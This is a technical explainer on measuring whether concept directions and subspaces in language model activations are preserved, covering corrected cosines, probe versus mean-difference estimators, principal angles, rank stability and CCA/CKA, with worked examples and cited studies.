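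$$C = \sqrt{\frac{(x_1 \cdot y_2)(x_2 \cdot y_1)}{(x_1 \cdot x_2)(y_1 \cdot y_2)}}$$

Each dot product here is between directions estimated from different texts, so the errors in the two directions are independent. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses the same idea for correlations, dividing the geometric mean of the values between observers by that of the values within each observer. The vector lengths cancel, and no Spearman–Brown correction is needed because all four directions come from halves of the texts. The square root removes the sign, so *C* should be given a negative sign if both dot products in the numerator are negative.

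1. **Decide what must stay together.** If several texts share a topic, speaker or template, put them all in the same half. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took the same precaution when testing probes, and never divided one patient's activations between the training and test data. Choose the layer using other data, as Said and colleagues did with 10 of their 25 topics.
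2. **Average over many splits.** Average each of the four dot products over 100 or more random splits before calculating *C*. This makes a denominator near zero less likely.
3. **Check the reliabilities.** If the interval for either split-half cosine includes zero, report the uncorrected cosine and say that the data can't support a correction.
4. **Calculate a bootstrap interval.** Draw whole topics or speakers with replacement, put all copies of each in the same half, and recalculate *C*. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval. If copies end up in both halves, they create the shared noise that the split was meant to remove.
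5. **Test a case with no change.** Draw both sets of texts from the same condition and run the whole procedure, which should give a value near 1. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used a similar check for changes in a model's accuracy, resampling both groups from answers given under identical conditions.

Bootstrapping the ordinary cosine is less reliable. Each resampled direction contains the original sampling error plus new error from the resampling, so the cosines tend to be too low. In the running example, an observed cosine of 0.44 would give bootstrap values centred near 0.30. With few topics, an alternative is the *jackknife*, which leaves out one topic at a time. Said and colleagues used it for their 95% intervals, which contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulated datasets. They did not test it for corrected cosines.

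An equivalence test usually consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the acceptable range. A true cosine can't exceed 1, so only the lower end matters here. If the margin is 0.90, the direction counts as preserved at the 5% level when the whole 90% interval lies above 0.90.

| 90% interval for *C* | Conclusion with a margin of 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.80 | The direction changed by more than the margin |
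| 0.92 to 0.97 | The direction changed, but by less than the margin |
| 0.93 to 1.02 | No change detected, and any change is within the margin |
| 0.60 to 1.10 | No change detected, but a large change remains possible |

The margin should depend on how researchers plan to use the direction. A margin of 0.90 is reasonable if a probe or steering vector still works well enough after a 25-degree rotation, but researchers have to test whether it does on the model they are studying.

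## Do different estimators find the same direction?

More data reduces sampling noise, but a mean difference and a probe can point in quite different directions even with unlimited examples of one concept at one layer, because they estimate different quantities.

### What each estimator converges to

Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ be the mean activations for texts with and without the concept, and let *δ* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀. The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how much activations vary among examples of the same class. For paired texts, *d* is the difference between the two activations in a pair.

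| Estimator | Direction with unlimited data | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $\delta$ | Nothing; it joins the two class means |
| Fisher discriminant | $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ | The variance of the scores between classes, relative to the variance within them |
| Logistic regression | the $w$ that minimises $E[\log(1+e^{-y(w\cdot h+b)})]$, with $y = \pm 1$ | The probability the probe assigns to the correct labels |
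| First principal component of paired differences | top eigenvector of $E[dd^\top]$ | The average squared length of the differences along one line |

Sadeghi and Becker point out that logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant estimate the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. In that case, no other score has a higher AUROC. Otherwise the two directions can differ, since examples that a logistic probe already classifies confidently have little influence on its weights.

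The principal component is the top eigenvector of $E[dd^\top] = C + \delta\delta^\top$, where *d* is the difference within a pair, *δ* is the average difference, and *C* is the covariance of the differences. If the texts in each pair differ only in the concept, *C* is small and the component lies along *δ*. If they also differ in other ways, the component may follow the largest of those differences instead. Standard software subtracts the average difference first, which removes *δ* unless researchers have reversed the signs of a random half of the pairs.

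Suppose activations have two coordinates that are uncorrelated within each class, with within-class variances of 1 and 100, and the mean difference is (1, 1). The AUROCs below assume normal distributions, and the last row assumes that the two texts in a pair are otherwise unrelated.

| Estimator | Direction | Cosine with the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.56 |
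| Fisher discriminant or logistic regression | (1, 0.01) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| First principal component of paired differences | (0.005, 1) | 0.71 | 0.53 |

All three directions describe the same concept in the same layer, but the discriminant and the principal component have a cosine of only 0.02. The discriminant gives the second coordinate little weight because its difference of 1 is small compared with its standard deviation of 10.

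The discriminant can be even further from the mean difference. If the mean difference is (1, 10), the discriminant is proportional to (1, 0.1) and the cosine between them is 0.20. This is the lowest possible cosine when the largest variance is 100 times the smallest. With a ratio of 10,000, the cosine can fall to 0.02.

Results from real models cover almost this whole range. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines what models do when the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions. The mean difference had an average absolute cosine of 0.069 with a logistic probe and 0.022 with a covariance-adjusted direction, although all three separated the two outcomes well. Pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0125. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the cosine between the best probes and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46.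 The probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

By contrast, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that logistic regression and the mean difference gave nearly the same direction for compassion, with average cosines of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosines were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the lower value to greater overlap between the two classes. Regularisation can also bring the two directions closer, so a high cosine does not by itself mean that the variances are nearly equal.

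### Filters and patterns

The mean difference and the discriminant differ because the mean difference describes how a signal appears in the data, while the discriminant describes how to extract it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) call the first a *pattern* and the second a *filter* in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Probe weights are also a filter.

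One of their examples has two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). But the signal appears only in the first sensor, so its pattern is (1, 0). The large weight on the second sensor only cancels the heartbeat. A sentiment probe could likewise put a large weight on a coordinate that reflects text length rather than sentiment.

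The covariance of the activations converts a filter into a pattern. Suppose the activations *h* have mean zero, and let *s* = *w* · *h* be the score from the filter *w*.

1. Write each activation as *h* = *as* + *ε*, where *a* is the pattern and *ε* is the part of the activation that is uncorrelated with the score.
2. Multiply both sides by *s* and average. The term with *ε* vanishes, which leaves E[*hs*] = *a* E[*s*²].
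3. Since *s* = *h*ᵀ*w*, the left side is E[*hh*ᵀ]*w*, or Σ_h *w*, where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations.

The pattern is therefore

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top \Sigma_h w}$$

For two classes, Σ_h is the within-class covariance plus π(1 − π)*δδ*ᵀ, where π is the share of examples with the concept. Applying it to the Fisher discriminant gives

$$\Sigma_h \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta\right)\delta$$

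The bracket is a scalar, so the discriminant's pattern lies exactly along the mean difference. In the worked example with equally large classes, the filter (1, 0.01) gives the pattern (1.25, 1.25). For regularised probes and logistic regression, the pattern matches the mean difference only approximately.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements. The true pattern was the same in every dataset, but the noise covariance varied. Without regularisation, the weights from logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. With two types of regularisation, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The weights also varied much more from one dataset to another than the patterns did.

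Something similar happens in language models. Said and colleagues computed mean differences and logistic probes separately on each half of their sentiment data. In all 23 comparisons, the probe weights agreed less between halves than the mean differences did, and in 17 of them the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. The probes still predicted sentiment better than chance.

### How training settings move a probe's weights

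Researchers usually train probes with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. For the Fisher discriminant, Sadeghi and Becker write the effect as

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

where λ, the strength of the penalty, plays the same role as the ridge in whitening. In the worked example, the cosine with the mean difference rises from 0.71 with no penalty to 0.77 at λ = 10, 0.95 at λ = 100 and nearly 1 at λ = 1,000. A strong penalty has the same effect on logistic regression: it keeps the weights near zero, where the loss decreases fastest along the mean difference.

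The effect of a given penalty λ depends on the scale of the activations. The average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in the Llama model that Sadeghi and Becker studied and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. With λ = 10, the direction would be almost the mean difference in Llama and close to the unpenalised direction in Gemma. Because activations grow with depth, using the same λ at every layer can make a probe appear to rotate from one layer to the next. Setting λ to a fixed multiple of the average variance, as Sadeghi and Becker do, avoids this problem.

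Another solution is to standardise the activations by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does this before training logistic probes with a penalty of 10. But standardising also changes which direction the penalty favours. In the worked example, a very strong penalty gives (1, 1) without standardisation. With standardisation, it gives about (1, 0.012) after dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to convert it back to the original coordinates. The cosine between the two directions is 0.72. Said and colleagues converted their weights in this way before computing cosines. Without this step, weights from two layers would be in different coordinates.

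With fewer examples than dimensions, the data don't fully determine the weight vector. If the second coordinate is 0 in every text, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) give identical predictions, although their cosine is only 0.32. Weights that differ mainly along directions with little variance also give nearly identical predictions. An L2 penalty removes the ambiguity by setting unused weights to zero, but which weights are unused depends on the sample.

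A small sample also changes what the estimators converge to as the penalty shrinks. If a linear boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, logistic regression converges to the *maximum-margin* direction, which depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. The Fisher formula instead converges to the part of the mean difference that is orthogonal to all the within-class variation in the sample.

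How researchers combine tokens also affects how well a probe performs. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for sycophancy on replies that followed a template and differed mainly in the last word. On arithmetic, a topic not used in training, the mean difference at the last token performed best, with an AUROC of 0.879. The two probes that averaged over all tokens performed worst, because averaging diluted the difference in the last word.

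### How prompt format changes the direction

The direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven prompt formats on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring immediate rewards. The formats differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five example questions with answers. For each format and dataset, the researchers computed a mean-difference direction from 250 examples at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat.

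Directions for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise explains little of this variation. Within one format, directions from repeated draws of 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99, although draws this large from the same dataset probably overlap.

Part of the variation comes from token position. The researchers recorded the activation at the answer token if the prompt included an answer, and otherwise at the last token before the answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, reports cosines of 0.25 to 0.86 among formats with an answer and 0.32 to 0.44 among those without one. The lowest cosines overall therefore come from comparisons that changed both the format and the token position, but changing the format alone could still lower the cosine to 0.25.

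Despite these differences, all the formats steered the model towards the behaviour on average, and none was clearly best. With every format, steering moved roughly a third of the answers in the wrong direction. For many pairs of formats, the average steering effects on the 36 datasets had a correlation above 0.8, so those formats tended to work well for the same behaviours. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and some of those correlations were negative.

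Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each example's activation difference and the mean of all the differences. Datasets with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved in the wrong direction. The same was true of datasets whose two classes overlapped less along the mean difference. Steering moved 9.5% to 22.5% of answers in the wrong direction on the six most steerable datasets, depending on the format, and about half on the six least steerable.

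Agreement between directions is linked to steering success across behaviours but not across prompt formats. When the prompt contained an instruction but no answer, directions computed from only ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the full-data direction on most datasets, but steering did not work better. Every example uses the same pair of opposing instructions, which probably adds a constant difference that has little to do with how the model answers.

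Braun also measured how well each estimator separated the two classes. Datasets with better separation along the mean difference tended to have better separation along the logistic direction, but not significantly better separation along the Fisher direction. The classes did not overlap along the Fisher direction, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is only weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because Braun fitted and tested the Fisher direction on the same 1,000 activations, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points under almost any labelling.

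### Comparing probes across layers and contexts

A comparison across layers or contexts should therefore use the same estimator throughout, with the same standardisation, penalty strength relative to the variance, method of combining tokens and number of examples. The prompt format should also stay the same unless the study is testing it. Comparing a mean difference at layer 10 with a probe at layer 20 could give a cosine of 0.71 or 0.20 even if nothing had changed between the layers.

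Even with the same estimator, a change in the within-class covariance alone can rotate a discriminant. The mean difference can also rotate while the discriminant stays almost the same.

| Change between two layers | Cosine between mean differences | Cosine between discriminants |
|---|---|---|
| The variances go from 1 and 100 to 100 and 1, and the mean difference stays at (1, 1) | 1 | 0.02 |
| The mean difference goes from (1, 1) to (1, 10), and the variances stay at 1 and 100 | 0.77 | 0.996 |

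When the variances swap, the concept still shifts activations in the same way, but a probe needs different weights to separate that shift from other variation. The mean difference turns along a coordinate that is too noisy for the probe to use.

Two probes can therefore have a low cosine even if the model represents the concept in the same way. Gilg and colleagues trained preference probes on seven personas and found an average cosine of only 0.09. The model may represent preferences differently under each persona, or each persona prompt may change what else the activations contain. Converting each probe into a pattern, using the covariance of that persona's activations, would help to separate these explanations. In brain recordings, Haufe and colleagues found that filters often differed considerably even for the same person in the same session, while the patterns remained relatively stable.

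## How are concepts that occupy several dimensions compared?

A single direction suits a concept with two poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, but some concepts need more dimensions. If a model placed the months in order along a line, December and January would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours in the calendar. A circle keeps them close together but takes up two dimensions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, recovered such circles from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the words for months and weekdays. Categories with many values can take up more dimensions. For example, the mean activations for the ten digits can differ from their overall mean in up to nine independent directions.

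Directions like these form a *subspace*, which contains every vector one can make by adding multiples of them. Many sets of vectors describe the same subspace. One researcher might describe the plane of a circle with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The plane is the same, but every cosine between vectors from different pairs is 0.71 or −0.71. Comparing subspaces therefore requires a measure that doesn't depend on which vectors describe them.

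### Principal angles

*Principal angles* generalise the angle between two lines. Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, give the standard recursive definition:

1. Among all pairs of unit vectors with one from each subspace, find the pair *a*₁ and *b*₁ with the smallest angle. This angle is *θ*₁.
2. Find the smallest angle again, but only consider vectors *a*₂ perpendicular to *a*₁ and *b*₂ perpendicular to *b*₁. This angle is *θ*₂.
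3. Continue in the same way, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones from its subspace, until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

In practice, nobody has to search for these vectors. Let the columns of *A* be an orthonormal basis of one subspace, meaning perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together describe it, and let the columns of *B* be an orthonormal basis of the other. The singular values of *A*ᵀ*B* are the cosines of the principal angles:

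$$A^\top B = U\,\text{diag}(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots)\,V^\top, \qquad \cos\theta_i = \sigma_i$$

This works because the unit vectors in the first and second subspaces are *Ax* and *By*, respectively, where *x* and *y* have length 1. Their dot product is *x*ᵀ(*A*ᵀ*B*)*y*, and its maximum is the largest singular value of *A*ᵀ*B*. Each later singular value is the maximum when *x* and *y* must be perpendicular to the earlier solutions for *x* and *y*, respectively.

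A floor and a wall make a simple example. Both contain the line where they meet, and their other directions are perpendicular. If each basis starts with a vector along that line, then

$$A^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 1 and 0, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. Rotating the wall's basis by 45 degrees changes the top row to 0.71 and 0.71 but leaves the singular values at 1 and 0. The bases must still be orthonormal. Using raw probe weights as the columns would make the result depend on the lengths of the weight vectors, and some "cosines" could exceed 1.

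Like ordinary cosines, principal angles above 0 depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Summaries that disagree

Two subspaces of dimension *k* have *k* principal angles, which most studies reduce to one number. The most common choice is the mean squared cosine, or *overlap*:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{k}$$

The numerator on the right is the sum of the squared entries of *A*ᵀ*B*. The overlap is the average share of a vector's squared length that remains after projecting it from one subspace onto the other. For two lines it is the squared cosine, so an overlap of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.71. The *projection distance* is the square root of the sum of sin²*θᵢ*. When the dimensions are equal, it is √(*k*(1 − overlap)) and so contains the same information as the overlap. "Projection distance" can also mean the sine of the largest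 angle.

The table compares the floor and the wall with two other pairs of planes, which require at least four dimensions.

| Principal angles | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Mean cosine | Overlap | Projection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 90° (floor and wall) | 0° | 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 45° and 45° | 45° | 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 60° and 60° | 60° | 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.22 |

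The floor and the wall are the most similar pair by the smallest angle but the least similar by the largest. They have the same overlap as the planes at 45 degrees and the same mean cosine as the planes at 60 degrees. These differences matter in use because a concept transfers perfectly between the floor and the wall if it lies along the line they share, but not at all if it lies at right angles to that line. When both angles are 45 degrees, every direction in one plane keeps 71% of its length in the other.

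Some planes in real models are arranged almost like the floor and the wall. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, compared planes for different kinds of forbidden request with a plane for the decision to refuse. For requests that violate platform policies, the angles in Llama-3-8B were 5.9 and 88.3 degrees, so the planes nearly share one line and have almost nothing else in common. The overlap of 0.5 doesn't show this, because planes that are moderately similar throughout could have the same overlap. When there are only a few angles, it is best to report them all.

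Two subspaces of different dimensions have as many principal angles as the smaller one has dimensions. If a plane lies inside an eight-dimensional subspace, both angles are 0 and their squared cosines add up to 2. Dividing by the smaller dimension gives an overlap of 1, which is correct for testing whether the larger subspace contains the plane. Dividing by 8 gives 0.25, the share of the larger subspace that the plane covers. Fang and colleagues divide by the geometric mean of the two dimensions, which gives 0.5. An overlap of 1 therefore proves that two subspaces are identical only if their dimensions are equal or the divisor is larger than the smaller dimension.

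### How much overlap occurs by chance?

Each entry of *A*ᵀ*B* is the dot product of two unit vectors. If the subspaces are random, its square averages 1/*d*, as for any two random directions in *d* dimensions. The matrix has *k*² entries, so their squares add up to *k*²/*d* on average, and dividing by *k* gives the expected overlap:

$$E[\text{overlap}] = \frac{k}{d}$$

For *k* = 16 and *d* = 4,096, the overlap between two random subspaces is 0.004. Their smallest angle is the one between their best-matched directions, one from each subspace. The cosine of that angle is roughly 2√(*k*/*d*), according to a standard result about random matrices. Here that is 0.125, which gives an angle of about 83 degrees. The mean cosine is about 0.05, thirteen times the overlap, so each summary needs its own baseline.

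The smallest principal angle between random subspaces also shrinks quickly as their rank *k* grows. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 64 degrees at *k* = 199. The approximation overestimates the cosines for planes and other very small subspaces, but researchers can avoid this problem with a simulation. They can draw two matrices of random normal numbers with the right dimensions, make each matrix's columns orthonormal, compute the angles, and repeat this 1,000 times.

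Subspaces that span a large share of a space's dimensions overlap substantially by chance. Fang and colleagues looked for directions along which a model's activations barely vary during reasoning, so that later training could use them without damaging the model's ability to reason. They found 1,378 such directions out of 2,048 at the input to the first layer's attention step. Two random subspaces of that size have an expected overlap of 0.67.

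All these values assume that every direction is equally likely. If activations have an effective dimension of only 15, as measured by the participation ratio, two random planes have an expected overlap of about 2/15, or 0.13. The covariance-matched and shuffled-label baselines for single directions also work for subspaces.

### Rank and unstable subspaces

Researchers usually estimate a subspace by keeping the top *k* principal components of a set of activations or differences. The result can be unstable if the variance along component *k* is close to the variance along component *k* + 1, because a little noise can then change which of the two is kept.

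The Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, puts a limit on this instability. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal components. Let *E* be the error in the estimated covariance matrix, and ‖*E*‖ the largest error in the variance along any single direction. In one common form, the theorem says that the largest angle between the true and the estimated subspace satisfies

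$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{2\|E\|}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}$$

A subspace can turn only slightly if the estimation error is small compared with the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 5, 4.8 and 1, and the error is 0.11.

| Rank *k* | Gap | Bound on the sine | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.044 | 2.5° |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 90° (no guarantee) |
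| 3 | 3.8 | 0.058 | 3.3° |

An error of 0.11 can lower the eigenvalue of 5 to 4.89 and raise 4.8 to 4.91, so that the second and third components change places. At rank 2, the true and estimated planes then have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees and an overlap of 0.5, although the model is the same. Ranks 1 and 3 avoid the problem. Circles are an extreme case because points spaced evenly around a circle vary equally along both axes, so a rank that includes only one of them yields an arbitrary direction in the circle's plane.

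Published studies choose the rank in different ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses the rank at which intervening on the subspace works best, usually the largest tried. Sharma and colleagues tried ranks 1 to 3 in Gemma-2-9B. They removed the subspace for each kind of request from the activations and measured the change in the log-probability of "REFUSE" relative to "COMPLY". Removing one direction changed this margin by 2.1 for the targeted kind of request and 1.2 for the others. Removing two changed it by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three by 4.2 and 5.1. They chose rank 2 because it had a stronger effect than rank 1 and fewer side effects than rank 3.

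Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used a permutation test to choose how many directions to keep. They computed the mean activation for each value of a concept and kept the leading directions along which these means varied more than they did in 99% of 1,000 runs with shuffled labels. The median number of directions kept was nine and the highest was 199. Such a test shows that the means vary more along the kept directions than noise would explain, but it doesn't check for a wide gap in variance between the last direction kept and the next one.

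Resampling directly tests whether a subspace is stable, and the safest method is to estimate the subspace separately on two halves of the data and compare the results at several ranks. If the largest angle jumps at one rank and falls at the next, the cut-off at the first rank probably separates two components with similar variances. The average overlap between halves is also the natural baseline for the overlap between concepts, as the noise floor is for single directions.

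Another check is to increase the sample size until the subspace stops changing. Fang and colleagues compared subspaces estimated from smaller samples with one estimated from 4,096 examples, and the similarity levelled off beyond 512 examples in most layers.

### Do different kinds of refusal share a subspace?

Sharma and colleagues used 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. They ran each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies, and subtracted one final-token activation from the other. After centering these differences, they removed the two directions most closely related to the decision to refuse and kept the top two principal components as the category's plane.

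Because of the centering, these planes represent how the effect of the instructions varies from one request to another, rather than the usual mean-difference direction. The table shows average overlaps at the eighth layer from the end.

| Planes compared | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different categories | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Same category, resampled requests | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
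| Random planes | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The paper compares the categories' planes with random planes and concludes that the categories share structure and that their planes are stable. The middle row supports a more cautious reading. In Mistral, resampling the requests for one category gives planes that overlap by only a third, hardly more than the planes for different categories. The categories might therefore have nearly the same plane, and the low overlap between them could be mostly noise. The paper also notes that the leading eigenvalues are not well separated, in which case the Davis–Kahan bound allows large rotations.

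The random baseline is too low for the resampled planes. Each category had 60 training requests, so all its resampled planes lie within the same 59 dimensions or fewer. Random planes in 59 dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.034, about 70 times the value in the table. The measured overlaps are still well above 0.034.

Overlap also varies widely between the pairs behind these averages. In Gemma, it was 0.06 between harmful and sexual requests but 0.69 between deceptive and sexual ones. The 0.69 is higher than the average overlap of a Gemma category with itself, so some categories must have more stable planes than others, and each needs its own noise floor.

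The overlap between two categories' planes poorly predicted how much removing one category's plane affected the other category. Over 240 ordered pairs of categories and layers per model, the correlation between overlap and this effect was 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral. One possible reason is that the researchers excluded the two decision directions when measuring overlap but left them in the planes they removed from the model.

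Overlap between two planes is symmetric, so it also cannot explain why removing one plane has a larger effect than removing the other. In Gemma, removing the against-policy plane lowered the refusal margin for harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the harmful plane lowered the margin for against-policy requests by only 0.21.

### Shared subspaces in arithmetic

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They searched for a subspace at the last token that carries the answer. They adjusted a set of directions until copying the activation's components along them from one prompt to another also transferred the answer. They ran the search separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, using 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and addition.

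The mean cosine between the answer subspaces of different tasks rose around layers 16 to 20, far above its value for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. This baseline is probably too low, because every search started among the principal components that hold at least 90% of the variance, which gave the subspaces a common region of activation space. That shared starting point does not obviously explain why the overlap rose at those layers.

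The intervention results are much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers combined the subspaces of two tasks and copied the activation within the combined subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months. At layer 18, the model tended to answer "February", the month reached by counting to 14. Such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. The reverse transfer, from a question about months into an addition problem, produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers. The model had therefore computed an ordinary sum before converting it into a month, which similarity scores could not have shown.

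Principal angles also miss differences in how two tasks can place their values within the same subspace. For example, copying from weekday questions into addition problems gave numbers that were consistently about four too high. Similarly, if two circles of months lie in the same plane but one is a quarter turn ahead, their overlap is 1, yet a probe trained on one would be wrong by three months on the other.

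Kumar and colleagues studied 108 concepts in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as the digits, the carries and the partial products. They compared the subspaces of every pair of concepts at the "=" sign in GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B. A pair counted as overlapping if its smallest angle was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for random subspaces of the same ranks. On average, 78% to 91% of pairs counted as overlapping, depending on the model and the task.

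At the median rank of nine, the cut-off is about 75 degrees, or a cosine of 0.26 between the two closest directions. Two subspaces can meet it and have little else in common. The random subspaces also came from all 4,096 dimensions, so the uneven spread of the activations could have produced many of the matches.

Some of the overlap follows from arithmetic. In 23 × 17, the units digits multiply to 21, so the answer ends in 1. The mean activation for answers ending in 1 is therefore a weighted average of the means for the products 1, 21 and 81. The same holds for every other final digit, so the subspace for the final digit must lie inside the subspace for the product of the units digits, apart from any directions lost in choosing the ranks. An angle of 0 between the two subspaces is therefore not evidence of how the model computes the answer.

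To find out which concept a structure belongs to, Kumar and colleagues fitted curves, such as helices, to the activations in each subspace. They then removed the subspaces of related concepts and fitted the curves again. They counted a curve as the concept's own only if the evidence for it grew after the removal. In 81% of 1,330 cases, they classified the curve as inherited from the related concepts, though an inherited curve did not necessarily disappear. The classification did not predict whether the model used the curve. Disturbing the activations along the curve's directions changed the output noticeably in 41% of cases where the curve was the concept's own and 42% of cases where it was inherited.

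### Perpendicular subspaces with related contents

Low overlap can be as misleading as high overlap. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Each probe's weight vectors, one per option, span a subspace. The mean angle between the two subspaces rose from 60–80 degrees in the middle layers to nearly 90 degrees in the later ones, close to the 88.7 degrees expected for random subspaces.

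The researchers also projected the activations onto each subspace and compared the results with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one set of activations match those in another. CKA was between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 0.2 or less for random subspaces. The two results are compatible because activations along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together. Principal angles between probe weights do not reflect this, but canonical correlation analysis does because it computes principal angles between the sets of scores that two subspaces produce on the same texts.

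## What do CCA and CKA say about a single concept?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare everything that two layers represent about a set of texts, rather than a single direction. Both can give a perfect score even when a concept direction has turned by 90 degrees, and the CKA score can stay almost perfect even when the concept has disappeared.

Both scores start from two tables of activations, *X* and *Y*, whose rows must correspond to the same *n* texts in the same order. *X* holds the activations from one layer, and *Y* holds those from another layer or another model. The tables can have different numbers of columns, so the scores also work for models of different widths, where a cosine between directions is undefined. The first step for both scores is to subtract each column's mean.

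### From two tables to a score

A linear readout of *X* is a weighted sum of its columns, which gives every text a number. CCA compares the readouts of the two tables:

1. Find the readout of *X* and the readout of *Y* whose values have the highest correlation across the texts. This correlation is *ρ*₁.
2. Find the best pair again, but only among readouts that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same table. This gives *ρ*₂.
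3. Continue until the table with fewer dimensions has no readouts left, then average the *p* correlations or their squares.

In practice, one computes the singular value decomposition of each table. The columns of *U_X* are then the texts' scores on the principal components of *X*, scaled to length 1, and the canonical correlations are the singular values of *U_X*ᵀ*U_Y*. They are the cosines of principal angles in a space with one axis per text. The mean squared correlation is

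$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 = \frac{\|U_Y^\top U_X\|_F^2}{p}$$

Two variants reduce the influence of components with little variance, which may be mostly noise. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first keep only the principal components that explain 99% of each table's variance, then run CCA and average the correlations. Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to readouts that account for more of *X*:

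$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |h_i \cdot x_j|$$

Here *hᵢ* holds the values of the *i*-th readout of *X*, and *xⱼ* is the *j*-th column of *X*. The weights come from *X* alone, so swapping the two tables can change the result.

CKA compares similarities between texts:

1. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in *X*. The results form an *n* × *n* matrix, *XX*ᵀ, which records how similar the texts are at that layer. Do the same for *Y*.
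2. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the products. The sum equals the squared length of *Y*ᵀ*X*.
3. Divide by the lengths of the two similarity matrices.

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

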